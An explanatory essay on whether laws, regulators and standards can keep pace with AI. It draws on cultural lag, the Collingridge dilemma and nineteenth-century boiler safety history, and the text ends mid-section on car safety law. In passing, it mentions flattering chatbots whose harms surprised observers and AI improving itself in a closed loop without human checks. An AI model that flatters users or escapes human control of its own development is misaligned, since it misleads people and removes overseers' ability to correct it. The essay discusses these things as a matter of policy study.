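# Can institutions adapt as fast as AI capabilities grow?

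## What does it mean for institutions to keep pace with a technology?

Institutions are the bodies and settled rules through which a society governs conduct. They include legislatures, courts, regulators, standards bodies, insurers, and professions with their codes of practice. When a new technology changes what people can do, the people who run these bodies revise the rules. For example, legislators pass statutes, judges apply old doctrines to new facts, and insurers rewrite their policies. Institutional adaptation is change in laws, standards, professional norms and organisations in response to new conditions. With artificial intelligence (AI), it is uncertain whether institutions can adapt quickly enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment of the risks of general-purpose AI, contrasts the best systems, which improve markedly from one month to the next, with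 major legislation, which usually takes years.

Hard law consists of rules that a court or public authority can enforce, such as the European Union's AI Act. Soft law consists of measures that nobody can enforce directly. In the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, gives guidelines, principles, codes of conduct and private standards as examples. He adds that these measures can still create real obligations. A change in either hard or soft law counts as adaptation, so a country without an AI statute may still have adapted a good deal.

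AI capability is what a system can do in a laboratory or on a test, while diffusion is the spread of that capability into actual use. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) places both in a causal chain in which a developer builds a capability, the capability reaches users, some use of it causes an initial harm, and further damage follows. The paper uses "adaptation" only for measures that reduce the damage without changing which capabilities exist or how they spread. Institutional adaptation in the wider sense also includes rules on development and release.

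AI capabilities can advance much faster than they spread into use. In *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, Liu (2026) lists what slows the deployment of robots and other machines that combine AI with physical action: capital spending, safety certification, fitting the machine to the site, maintenance and redesigned workflows. A labour ministry three years behind the latest research may therefore be much closer to what warehouses are using. This delay, which chatbots don't have, gives institutions more time to adapt, but Liu warns that it may not last, since software updates could carry later improvements across many sites at once.

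### From cultural lag to the pacing problem

In 1922, the American sociologist William Ogburn called institutional delay "cultural lag". He distinguished material culture (tools, factories and goods) from the laws, customs and organisations that shape how people live with it. The two depend on each other but change at different speeds, and in modern times material culture usually changes first. Society is maladjusted until the rest catches up.

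Ogburn tested the idea on industrial accidents in the United States. He judged that machine industry had made injuries common enough to call for a compensation system by 1850–70, yet the states had satisfactory workers' compensation laws only by about 1915. In the meantime, injured workers had to sue for negligence under common law, which gave employers strong defences and which legislatures softened only piecemeal. The lag was roughly half a century, but that figure is uncertain because, although the laws have recorded dates, Ogburn had to judge in hindsight when people began to need them. Later estimates of institutional delay face the same difficulty. *William Fielding Ogburn*, a profile of the sociologist, summarises the theory as one in which continual technical change creates new lags while old ones close.

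Ogburn's lag is mostly a matter of slowness, but David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that even a quick institution would struggle to control a technology. He started from the premise that people must know that a technology has, or will have, harmful effects, and must be able to change it to avoid them (Croy 1996, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*). The two conditions are seldom met at the same time. The dilemma is that early on, while people can still steer a technology, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify restraining its development. Once those consequences are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 engineers could easily have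 altered its design, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Later generations could see these effects but found the car very hard to change.

As worded, the dilemma leaves more room for control than its reputation suggests, because control can be slow and costly but still possible, and ignorance can be partial. Croy points out that forecasters could say far more about the electric car in 1990 than anyone could about the petrol car in 1908. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a *UCLA Law Review* article that draws on some forty years of environmental and safety regulation, offers further hope because it notes that a new technology may do harm in a familiar way. A novel factory process, for example, still emits pollutants that chemists understand. The same article finds that control is harder when a technology is a diffuse, expansive and weakly defined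 capability. General-purpose AI fits that description rather well, although particular uses, such as telephone fraud, do harm in familiar ways.

Collingridge's own answer was corrigibility. Since errors are certain, he argued, decision-makers should keep other options open and prefer choices whose mistakes they can discover early and undo at low cost. Genus and Stirling complain that writers cite the dilemma constantly but engage much less with the rest of Collingridge's work. Croy examines the remedy and objects that flexibility costs money, and that nobody can estimate in the early days of a technology how much of it is worth buying. This is a reason not to insist on corrigibility everywhere, but it doesn't undermine Croy's more modest advice to ensure that at least some of the alternatives under development are easy to correct.

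The pacing problem is the claim that technology changes faster than the law and regulation meant to govern it. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) is a book on this problem. In a chapter of the book, Marchant claims that fields such as computing and DNA sequencing had been growing exponentially, while legislatures, agencies and courts had become slower in recent decades. Both trends could widen the gap. In one of Marchant's examples, the US Congress tied clean-up requirements to an ozone standard and made no allowance for changes in that standard, although the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to update it periodically. This was a failure to plan for new knowledge, but it has little to do with pace, because better drafting would have prevented it however fast or slow the science moved.

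Andrew Askland, who wrote the introduction to the same volume, considers a compromise in which lawyers wait until a technology nears the market. He rejects it because judges and regulators cannot apply principles to facts they misunderstand, because they learn more easily by following a field from early on, and because a technology may by then be "locked in" to other systems. These are reasons to understand a technology early, which takes fewer resources and carries less risk than legislating early. In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) apply the dilemma and the pacing problem together to AI, and warn that prescriptive mandates can freeze early assumptions into law.

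### Recognition, decision and implementation

An institution's delay in responding to a technology can be divided into three stages. Recognition lag is the time it takes to notice a problem, decision lag is the time to adopt a rule, and implementation lag is the time to put the rule into force. A single figure for the whole delay doesn't show how long each stage took.

In a hypothetical case, criminals begin to use AI voice clones to talk bank customers into transferring money. The banks record the thefts as ordinary telephone fraud, and nobody sees the pattern until an analyst at the banking regulator compares the complaints in month 14, so the recognition lag is 14 months. The regulator drafts a rule that banks must call customers back on a known number before any large transfer to a new payee. It consults the industry and adopts the rule in month 32, so the decision lag is 18 months. Banks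 then have 12 months to change their systems, which is the implementation lag, and the rule takes effect in month 44.

Each delay has its own remedy. Better coding of complaints would have shortened the first 14 months, but reforming rule-making procedure would not have. Economists divide the delays of economic policy in a similar way. *Fiscal-Monetary Activism* (1972) quotes Milton Friedman on three types of lag, the first being between the need for action and the recognition of that need. Friedman linked the lags to the limits of prediction, and this link matters for technology too, because the official who starts drafting in month 14 has to guess what telephone fraud will look like in month 44.

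Analysts can also disagree about which event marks the end of the lag. Liu counts a response as substantive only if it changes an enforceable obligation, opens a formal review, activates a funded adjustment scheme or delivers material support. Public statements and preliminary consultations do not qualify. By that test, a regulator that opened a formal review in month 16 would have responded 28 months before the call-back rule protected anyone. Liu also notes that officials may react promptly to the deployments they can see while most deployments go unreported, in which case a short measured lag is weak evidence that institutions are keeping pace.

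### Three readings of "keeping pace"

People who ask whether institutions can keep pace with AI may have one of three standards in mind. The most literal is that rules should change as fast as the technology does. The second is that institutions should act before harm becomes irreversible. The third is that institutions should reduce harm faster than it accumulates.

Keeping pace could mean changing as fast as the technology does, which is the easiest standard to measure but the hardest to defend. If models improve every few months, almost no legislature meets this standard, and one that did would change the law too often for citizens and firms to plan around it. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that stability and generality are among the law's chief virtues, and that lawmakers who hurry to regulate a new technology may lock in its early designs and protect the firms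 already in the market.

Whether institutions act before irreversible harm occurs depends on the kind of harm. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes a common pattern in which regulators clean up polluting cars after millions are already on the road. The article counts this as a success only if the environment can withstand the pollution in the meantime without suddenly collapsing. A bank can repay stolen savings, but nobody can reverse a death, and a person whose fake intimate image has spread online may never regain control of it.

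A slow institution can meet the standard of reducing harm faster than it accumulates. Suppose that in the voice-clone case monthly losses start at zero and grow by £250,000 each month. When the call-back rule takes effect in month 44, customers are losing £11 million a month and have lost £242 million in all. The spread of cloning tools would still add £250,000 to monthly losses each month, but as banks bring more accounts under the rule, it takes off £500,000. Monthly losses therefore fall by £250,000 each month and reach zero after another 44 months. The regulator never amends its one rule while the cloning software is updated repeatedly, so it is much too slow to match the software's pace, but it still brings the harm down. Whether it acted before irreversible harm depends on whether the victims get their money back.

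An institution can pass this test and still allow a great deal of damage. Customers lose another £242 million while monthly losses decline, bringing the total to £484 million. If the rule had come into force after 22 months, half the delay, with everything else the same, the total would have been £121 million, a quarter as much. This is because the problem would have been smaller when the rule took effect and would have ended sooner.

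### The arithmetic of delay

If speed is the standard, the gap is how much capability grows between when a rule is first needed and when it takes legal force. Suppose some measure of capability doubles every *d* months and a rule takes legal force *L* months after it is first needed. By then, the measure has grown by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*). With a delay of 36 months and a doubling time of 6 months, the factor is 2^6, or 64.

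| Delay until the rule applies | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 6 months | Doubling every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 8-fold | 4-fold | 2-fold |
| 36 months | 512-fold | 64-fold | 8-fold |
| 60 months | 32,768-fold | 1,024-fold | 32-fold |

The growth factors from each lag multiply. At a 6-month doubling time, the bank example's lags of 14, 18 and 12 months contribute factors of about 5, 8 and 4, or roughly 160 in total. Saving six months at any stage halves the result. The formula is also very sensitive to the doubling time, *d*. For a rule that takes 36 months, reducing *d* from 6 months to 4 has the same effect as adding 18 months of legal delay, so a small disagreement about the doubling time can matter more than a large procedural reform.

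A 64-fold rise in a capability measure is not the same as a 64-fold rise in harm, which depends on how widely the tool spreads and what people do with it. More importantly, the formula leaves out what the rule covers. A rule becomes outdated when it refers to something that technical progress changes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of thresholds based on training compute, the amount of calculation used to build a model. Some governments use these thresholds to decide which developers must manage risks. But developers can now also improve a model's performance by using more computation while it answers, and a threshold that counts only training compute may not capture that gain.

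A ban on making or sharing fake intimate images of a real person without consent applies equally whether the offender used a crude generator or one that scores 64 times higher on some measure. The offence depends on the image and the missing consent, so the ban can keep its wording as generators improve. Dickinson argues more generally that the law of fraud and of harm to others predates AI and applies to it without amendment. Dickinson contrasts this with the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which Congress aimed at hackers and later extended to practically any machine on the internet. Prosecutors and private litigants applied it far beyond its original purpose before the courts narrowed it again. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that interpretation can also adapt the law to some extent without amendment, but expects the pacing problem to return with AI systems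 that differ markedly from present ones.

Dickinson concludes that new technology rarely calls for new law, but the durability of general rules does not support so strong a claim. General rules last well where they exist, but some harms may fall outside every existing category. Enforcement can also fall behind even when the law is sound. If cheap tools raise the number of fake images 64-fold, and police and courts can handle only as many cases as before, the share they handle falls to one sixty-fourth of its former level. Parliament would not need to amend the law, but the police would need far more investigators or a much quicker way to get images taken down.

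## Why do some expect AI to outrun institutions, and others expect institutions to cope?

People who expect AI to outrun institutions usually argue that AI capabilities change within months, major laws take years, and serious harm can occur before those laws pass, so institutions will act too late. This conclusion holds only if no rule already in force would prevent or repair the harm. Those who expect institutions to cope mostly accept that AI improves quickly and legislatures act slowly, but they dispute how soon a new capability does harm and how much of that harm falls outside existing law.

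### The case that institutions will be late

Bengio and colleagues make the strongest official version of the argument in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for which more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. They describe an "evidence dilemma", in which AI systems gain capabilities quickly but evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. This is close to Collingridge's dilemma, although Collingridge worried mainly that the technology itself would become hard to change. That worry also applies to open-weight models, which nobody can recall once their developers have published the trained parameters for anyone to download.

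There is good evidence that AI capabilities are growing rapidly. When ChatGPT launched in 2022, AI systems could not reliably pass professional licensing exams in law and medicine or write working software from a simple prompt. Three years later they could do both. In about a year, AI agents went from reliably completing programming tasks that take a person under 10 minutes to reliably completing some that take half an hour. Bengio and colleagues add that this pace makes it harder for institutions to build the capacity to govern AI, and that developers have commercial reasons to keep important information to themselves.

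They give a good deal of space to measures that help a society absorb shocks, such as stronger critical infrastructure, but they recommend no particular policy and do not conclude that institutions will fail. In *The Destabilising Effect of Technology*, Gabe and Shimi (2026) are much gloomier. They claim that society has lost its ability to absorb technological shocks consistently, and that people find the destructive uses of a technology more easily than the constructive ones because it is easier to destroy than to build. The first claim implies that societies used to absorb shocks well, which is hard to reconcile with the half-century gap Ogburn found between dangerous machinery and workers' compensation. The second is more troubling because it gives a reason to expect harm early.

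### The speed of use

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 paper by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, sets out the best-known contrary view. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect large effects, but over decades. They separate invention (new methods, such as large language models) from innovation (products that use those methods), adoption (a person's or firm's decision to use a product) and diffusion, and each stage has its own limits on how fast it can move. If they are right, a sudden leap in methods need not produce a sudden effect on society. Institutions would need to keep pace with the use of AI, which depends on how fast people and organisations change their habits.

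Part of their evidence comes from high-stakes decisions. They listed about 50 applications in which organisations use predictions about individuals to make decisions about them, in areas such as criminal justice and insurance, and found that most still used simple statistical techniques that are decades old. Safety is a major reason organisations have been slow to adopt newer techniques. For example, the health-software company Epic made a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal testing but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is a response to sepsis and so no use as a warning.

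Everyday use also looked shallower than headlines suggested. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Bengio and colleagues call adoption rapid and count at least 700 million weekly users of leading systems. The two accounts are compatible because one measures hours and the other counts people. Hours are more informative about harms that grow with reliance on AI, while the number of users is more informative about harms that a single use can cause. The figures for hours are also more than two years old, which is a long time in this field.

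A more basic difficulty is that institutions create some of the speed limits. Narayanan and Kapoor observe caution in high-stakes fields and note that regulators often enforce it, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for medical devices. Slow diffusion in medicine is therefore partly a sign that an institution is already doing its job, and it gives little reassurance about fields with no such regulator. Their example of a poor outcome is social media, where regulators acted slowly and it is very hard to trace a harm to a fault in the product, unlike in a car crash.

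In a September 2025 guide to the essay, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor summarise their thesis as the claim that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, which leaves many chances to intervene between a new capability and its effects. They also concede that early internet users had years to learn while computers became cheaper and connections improved, whereas a new AI capability reaches everyone at once. They think this has made diffusion only slightly faster, because habits and organisations still change slowly, but it has removed a period in which users and regulators could learn while few people were using the technology.

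They also never said that present institutions are fast enough. In the 2025 essay, they grant that safety regulation could come too late if people rapidly adopted AI for consequential tasks, and they call the slow pace of regulation a problem even if the spread of AI never speeds up. They propose resilience, which means taking steps before harm occurs to limit the damage when it does. These steps include early-warning systems, mandatory reporting of adverse events, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government.

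### What changed by November 2026

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, written for a research organisation they were founding, restate the position that human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects. They hold this view even though they call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They place themselves between two camps. One expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to overcome every obstacle. The other treats existing professions, procedures and organisations as fixed and wants the technology to fit them.

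The 2025 essay had already compared AI to electricity, so calling it transformative conceded little. The attitude to institutions changed more. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor stressed that people could keep control of AI without "drastic policy interventions", meaning measures such as licences to build powerful models. By November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues thought that adaptation would require "dramatic institutional change". The two statements are compatible, and the 2025 essay had also complained of excessive procedure in government. But that essay treated the slowness of institutions mostly as a reason for calm, whereas by 2026 it was also a problem to fix. In medicine, for example, Kapoor and colleagues accept the sceptical point that AI can speed up drug discovery but not the clinical trials, which take years, and then ask how regulators could make the trials faster.

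They also now give more attention to recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that produces better AI. In the 2025 essay, they discussed it only briefly and expected automation to increase gradually. In a footnote to the September guide, they conceded that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if developers achieved it. The first question on the research agenda in their 2026 text is how to measure progress towards it. Kapoor and colleagues report that in their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote. They see a growing gap between AI performance on such work and on tasks whose results are easy to check.

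In a separate 2026 note, Narayanan wrote that human control can break down in a fully closed loop of self-improvement, and that such a loop is arguably a better target for regulation than thresholds based on computing power. A rule of that kind would govern how companies develop AI, whereas the 2025 essay approved of regulators who concentrated on how it is used.

The later position is that institutions can cope if they reform. *On Reverse Alignment* (Scully, 2026) describes a related programme, whose founders hold that a technology's gains appear only once organisations and governance have adapted to it. But reform may not happen. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the United States is bad at ordinary policymaking, after decades of accumulating veto points and procedural requirements. Resilience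 requires legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, so it depends on the policymaking ability they find lacking. They had yet to see concrete federal action even on transparency and auditing, which people on both sides of the debate support.

### Existing law and the image of a race

Some critics object to framing the question as a race between fast technology and slow law. Nelson (2025), in *Disrupting the Disruption Narrative*, an essay for the US National Academy of Engineering, calls this picture incomplete and inaccurate. Like Dickinson, Nelson points out that existing law applies to a new technology from the first day, and adds that using that law is often the fastest response. Two US agencies, for example, were able to act without waiting for Congress to pass an AI law. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission issued guidance in 2022 on how the Americans with Disabilities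 Act applies to hiring software, and the Federal Trade Commission began a campaign in 2024 against companies that used AI tools to deceive people.

Nelson also doubts that fast technological change naturally leaves gaps in the law. When Uber expanded in the United States, it chose markets where the rules for alternative transport services were undefined, and ride-hailing companies argued that app-based services were a new category outside taxi regulation. New York's established system of taxi licences gave officials legal grounds to resist for a time. On this view, a company can create a gap on purpose, and the claim that AI is too new for existing law helps it do so.

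In *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), the legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses sorted the legal problems that follow technical change into four kinds: conduct that calls for a new rule, doubt about how an old rule applies, rules that now cover too much or too little, and rules that have become obsolete. This means only particular rules fall behind, so a legislator learns very little about which ones to fix from a general claim that "the law" can't keep up with technology.

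This criticism exposes the hidden assumption in the pessimistic argument, but it has limits. A gap hurts people just as much if it was created deliberately. Even sound law needs enforcement, which depends on who is in office. Nelson cites President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which committed the federal government to enforcing existing consumer protection law. President Trump's administration revoked the order in early 2025. Nelson also accepts that some features of AI need new instruments, and that rules based on stable definitions may be a poor fit because some systems keep changing after release.

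### Where each side is weakest

The pessimists' firmest premise is that AI capabilities change within months. But test results can overstate how useful a system is in practice, as Bengio and colleagues and Narayanan and Kapoor both warn. The premise that major laws take years holds for most legislation, but institutions can sometimes act faster by other means, as the agencies did by using old statutes. The dispute is therefore largely about whether harm arrives before anyone can respond, which varies greatly from one harm to another.

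Narayanan and Kapoor's reply is weakest for harms that don't require wide adoption. In their essay on government intervention, they acknowledge that an attacker can cause damage without waiting for any organisation to redesign its work. For misuse, they rely instead on a separate argument about whether attackers or defenders gain more from a given capability. On cybersecurity, they point out that automated tools have long found software flaws on a scale no person could match, and that defenders adopted these tools. But they also recall an earlier period when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines, and they think government action might have reduced the damage.

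They argue that restricting powerful models would gain little time, because they estimate that openly available models trail the best closed ones by a few months at most. If so, hospitals, schools and power grids, which they describe as under-defended, also have only a few months to prepare after a dangerous capability first appears, which is the gap the pessimists fear. The estimate supports strengthening defences in advance, but it gives little reason to expect that institutions will manage it. There is more room to prevent biological attacks, because an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and governments can tighten the screening of orders for synthetic biology products now.

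Consumer products are also a problem for the reply, since people can start using a chatbot without their workplace changing. Bengio and colleagues report that AI companion apps have tens of millions of users, a small share of whom show signs of increased loneliness and less social contact. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that some harmful effects of flattering chatbots took most observers by surprise. For such products, the delay in recognizing a harm may matter more than the time a legislature needs to respond.

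The pessimistic argument is weakest where existing law already covers the harm and courts can reach the responsible party. An employer whose software screens out disabled applicants is subject to the same statute as one who screens them out by hand. Hacking is also illegal, but that gives a hospital little protection from an attacker abroad whom police cannot arrest. A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, points out that the 2025 essay's case for the slow diffusion of AI is not an argument against new laws on current harms such as deepfakes.

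### What would count as evidence

Narayanan and Kapoor themselves name one test, which is how quickly people adopt AI for consequential tasks. If hospitals, courts or banks handed over important decisions within a year or two of a new capability, before any regulator had examined the practice, that would strongly support the pessimists. Attacks that kept outpacing repairs would also support them, as would a developer that let AI improve itself without human checks. This last case is so important because of the view Williams (2026) sets out in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, that superintelligence would transform the world very soon after it arrived, rather than over decades as electricity did.

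Evidence that institutions can cope would include wide but shallow use of AI, successful enforcement of old statutes against AI companies, and attacks that rise for a while and then fall as defenders adopt the same tools. Government money for resilience would count too, since the optimists' case now depends on it. An impressive new model would not settle the question, because Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly. Their thesis is therefore hard to test without data on use and harm, which are scarce. The AI Incident Database draws on news reports, so a low count may mean that institutions are coping or that journalists have missed the harm.

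## How long did law and standards take to catch up with earlier technologies?

The US National Institutes of Health issued rules for recombinant DNA research three years after scientists published the method, while Congress did not pass a general car safety law until 58 years after Ford's first mass-market car. For most earlier technologies, the delay fell between these two. The delay alone is a poor measure of how well institutions performed, because some early rules achieved nothing and some harms declined before any rule existed. Steam boilers are the best case for judging whether institutions' efforts reduced harm, because historians have estimated both the traffic and the deaths on American steamboats over decades in which courts, insurers, engineers and legislators all tried to make boilers safer.

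### Steamboat boilers

Steamboats on the Mississippi, the Ohio and their tributaries used light, high-pressure engines. When a boat stopped for passengers, the crew kept the fires going, but the pumps that fed water to the boilers stopped because they ran off the main drive shaft. The water level fell, and the fire heated and weakened the exposed metal until it could no longer withstand the pressure. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) gives this as the reason most explosions happened at or near docks. Engineers also had a reason to run at dangerous pressures, since a boat that lacked power in a fast current could hit rocks or another vessel. Such accidents drowned many more passengers than explosions killed, according to *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008).

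Boiler explosions troubled the steamboat industry from about 1816. A committee of Philadelphia's city councils recommended pressure tests and a second safety valve, locked so that crews could not tamper with it, but the state legislature ignored the advice. Alabama passed an inspection law in 1826, and five other states followed over the next decade. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* calls these laws virtually ineffective, because each applied only to travel within one state and a boat on the lower Mississippi could pass through ten.

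Congress took longer to act. In 1824 the Aetna exploded in New York harbour and killed 13 people, but the House bill that followed died. According to *Gently Down the Stream* (2002), a student paper at Harvard, the most serious obstacle was doubt about whether Congress could interfere with private property and how far its power over commerce extended. No one knew why boilers exploded, either. In 1830 the Helen McGregor blew up at Memphis, killing some 60 people according to Langlois and colleagues, or 40 according to Bernhardt, and the House told the Treasury to investigate. The Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for applied science, to run experiments, in what historians consider the first federal research grant. Between 1831 and 1836 the Institute's team tested boilers and blew some up in a quarry. They disproved the popular theory that water inside a boiler broke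 down into hydrogen, which then exploded, and showed that a boiler could burst without a sudden rise in pressure.

These findings reached Congress first, and recognition lag lasted more than a decade longer for the people who ran the boilers. The Institute printed only 500 copies of its report, apart from instalments in its own journal, and confusion about the causes of explosions continued until 1849, when the Commissioner of Patents published long extracts in a printing of 10,000.

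In April 1838 the steamboat Moselle exploded near Cincinnati, killing 151 people. By July Congress had passed the first federal safety regulation. It required an inspection every six months but gave inspectors no criteria to apply. Boat owners paid the inspector $5 each time, which was his only income from the work, and inspections were often perfunctory or fraudulent. The Act left much of the rest to the courts, treating an explosion as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise and making crew members liable to manslaughter charges for negligent deaths. Few victims sued, partly because many owners had no money to pay damages. The criminal provision was stricter on paper. In 1853 the federal circuit court for the Southern District of New York held in *United States v. Farnham* that prosecutors did not have to prove wilful misconduct by a captain.

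In the five years after the 1838 Act, the average steamboat explosion rate on the western rivers was less than half that of the five years before. But the rate had been just as low in 1831 and 1832, and when Langlois and colleagues allowed for the long downward trend, they found no significant effect of the law. Their rates and traffic estimates imply about 940 deaths in the 14 years to 1838 and about 1,560 in the next 14. Deaths rose because traffic grew so fast, even though the risk per mile fell by roughly two-thirds. These figures leave out the coasts and the Great Lakes. Louis Hunter, the leading historian of western steamboats, estimated 3,270 deaths across the whole country between 1816 and 1848, and *Exploding Steamboats, Senate Debates, and Technical Reports*, a book about the 1838 bill, puts the number killed by then at more than 2,000.

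The second federal Act, in 1852, was much stronger. It created the Steamboat Inspection Service, whose inspectors had to test each passenger boat's boilers every year by filling them with water and raising the pressure to one and a half times the working level. Inspectors could order changes at any time, and they licensed engineers and pilots. The Act also required an adequate water supply, iron plate stamped according to its quality, and a safety valve in a locked case. Western owners supported much of this because the government would pay for the inspections. Langlois and colleagues put the Act's limit on working pressure at 110 pounds per square inch, while Bernhardt puts it at 150. In practice, crews usually exceeded both figures, running at between 175 and 200, and inspectors were satisfied if they could hold boats to 170.

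Deaths still fell sharply. The western-river estimates imply about 900 deaths in 1848–52 and about 230 in 1853–57, although traffic rose by nearly half. *Steamboat Act of 1852*, an encyclopedia entry, reports more than 700 deaths from seven explosions in eight months before the Act. That is hard to reconcile with the western-river estimates, which give about 240 deaths for all of 1852, unless most of the victims died on other waters.

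To judge how much of the fall was due to the law, Langlois and colleagues projected the earlier trend forward. In 1853 the actual explosion rate was less than a quarter of the projected one, but by 1860 it was nearly three-fifths. The Act therefore seems to have brought forward a decline that was already under way. Some of the early drop may not be due to the law at all, because just before 1852 boat owners widely adopted clearer water gauges, stronger boiler heads and a separate pump that fed the boilers while the boat stood at the dock. The timing of the statistical break is also imprecise, since the researchers found significant, though weaker, effects when they tested 1854 and 1856 as the date of the law.

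The new regulators also made at least one expensive mistake. The Evans safety guard used an alloy that melted at a set temperature to warn the crew that the boiler was overheating. By 1855 the Treasury had installed it on hundreds of boats as a precaution against incompetent engineers. Bernhardt reports that the guard apparently worked badly, and that engineers resisted it as a threat to their control over their machinery until its use ended in the early 1860s. They kept using the steam gauge, the water gauge and the ordinary safety valve.

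The fall in deaths did not fully last either. In 1858–60 explosions killed about 115 people a year on the western rivers, close to the annual average between the two Acts, although boats were carrying more than twice as much traffic. By then, other dangers were at least as serious. Of the 474 steamboat deaths that *Scientific American* reported for 1860, explosions caused 80, while a single collision on Lake Michigan caused 300. In April 1865, more than a decade after federal inspection began, the steamboat *Sultana* exploded near Memphis. *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a history by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, puts the death toll at more than 1,500, though some historians count fewer.

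### Boilers on land

Federal inspection covered boats, but most boilers were in factories and mills. In 1869 Scientific American's *Boiler Explosions* estimated that there were hundreds of boilers on land for every one on water, and demanded compulsory inspection at the owners' expense. The magazine believed that most states already had laws providing for some kind of supervision, but judged the supervision so inefficient that it amounted to almost nothing. According to ASME's *Engineering History*, no state had a legal code for boiler construction during the nineteenth century.

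Insurers acted on boiler safety well before the states did. In 1855, a year after a disastrous explosion in England, boiler users in Manchester set up an association to inspect boilers, though it paid nothing when one exploded. A rival added insurance in 1859, and the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company brought the combined service to the United States in 1866. *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, which Fitch wrote for fellow insurers around 1916, describes how the business worked. The early premium rose with boiler pressure from 1 to 1.5% of the sum insured, so owners who ran their boilers harder paid for the extra risk. A factory with two boilers and $4,000 of cover paid $40 a year at 80 pounds of pressure and up to $60 at higher pressures. By Fitch's time, insurers spent about half of all premium income on inspection. In the decade to 1915, inspectors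 found 1.69 million defects and classed more than a tenth of them as dangerous.

These numbers suggest that insurance prevented many explosions, but insurers could inspect only the boilers of owners who chose to buy a policy. Hartford's records for 1880, printed in Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* in March 1881, show 170 explosions, 259 deaths and 555 injuries. Sawmills and other woodworking plants had the most explosions, with 47. ASME counts 159 explosions in 1880 and more than 2,000 over the following decade. About 100,000 boilers were in service by 1890, so at least one in every 500 was exploding each year. Typical working pressures were also rising, from 30 pounds per square inch in 1850 to 80 in 1890.

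Courts put little pressure on factory owners in these years, because employers still had strong common-law defences against injured workers, such as blaming a colleague's mistake. Aldrich, in *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970*, cites surveys from about 1900 in which only about half of fatally injured workers' families recovered anything, and the average award was about half a year's pay. With awards this small, owners had little reason to buy much insurance against workers' deaths. Between 1911 and 1921, 44 states passed workers' compensation laws. Fitch reports that these laws, together with stricter liability, led owners to buy much larger policies. The legislation made insurance more effective, but it came half a century after insurers had begun inspecting.

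An explosion at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, which killed 58 people and injured 117, finally led to a code for building boilers. It almost certainly happened on Monday 20 March 1905, the date given in *The Brockton Boiler Explosion* (2010), a reprint from Hartford's magazine of April 1905. ASME gives 10 March, but that was a Friday, and the magazine appeared within weeks of the explosion. Massachusetts had a five-member Board of Boiler Rules in 1906 and statewide rules by 1908.

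Other states began to write different rules, which was awkward for manufacturers who sold across state lines. In 1911 ASME appointed a committee to draft a common code, and it published the 1914 edition in 1915. Some manufacturers objected to limits on pressure, one Philadelphia boilermaker accused the society of trying to sabotage his company, and railway managers wanted separate inspection rules. The code had legal force only in states that adopted it, and those states could enforce it differently. In 1919 seven chief inspectors therefore founded the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors, which aimed at "one code, one inspector, and one stamp". Eventually, 49 of the 50 states wrote parts of the code into law.

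The number of lives the code saved is hard to estimate. ASME calls the safety record of equipment built to the code outstanding but gives no death count to compare with the 259 deaths in 1880. *Pressure vessel safety*, an article in the *Oak Ridge National Laboratory Review*, credits codes and standards with making catastrophic failures rare. That is plausible, but boilermakers also gained better steel and welding over the same decades, and many factories replaced their steam engines with electric motors. The evidence is a little more direct for railway locomotives. The Interstate Commerce Commission, a federal regulator, took control of the design and inspection of locomotive boilers shortly before the First World War, and Fitch noticed fewer explosions within a few years.

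### Cars and medicines

Ford began selling the Model T in 1908. Connecticut had already set a speed limit for cars in 1901, and other states were soon registering vehicles and licensing drivers. But for nearly sixty years, American regulators focused mostly on drivers and left car design to manufacturers. Well over a million Americans died on the roads in that time, and by the mid-1960s about 50,000 were dying each year. Ralph Nader's 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed* blamed manufacturers for designs that made crashes deadlier. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate Nader, a lawyer, and its president had to apologise before a Senate subcommittee. Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act in September 1966, and most of the first federal standards applied to cars built from January 1968.

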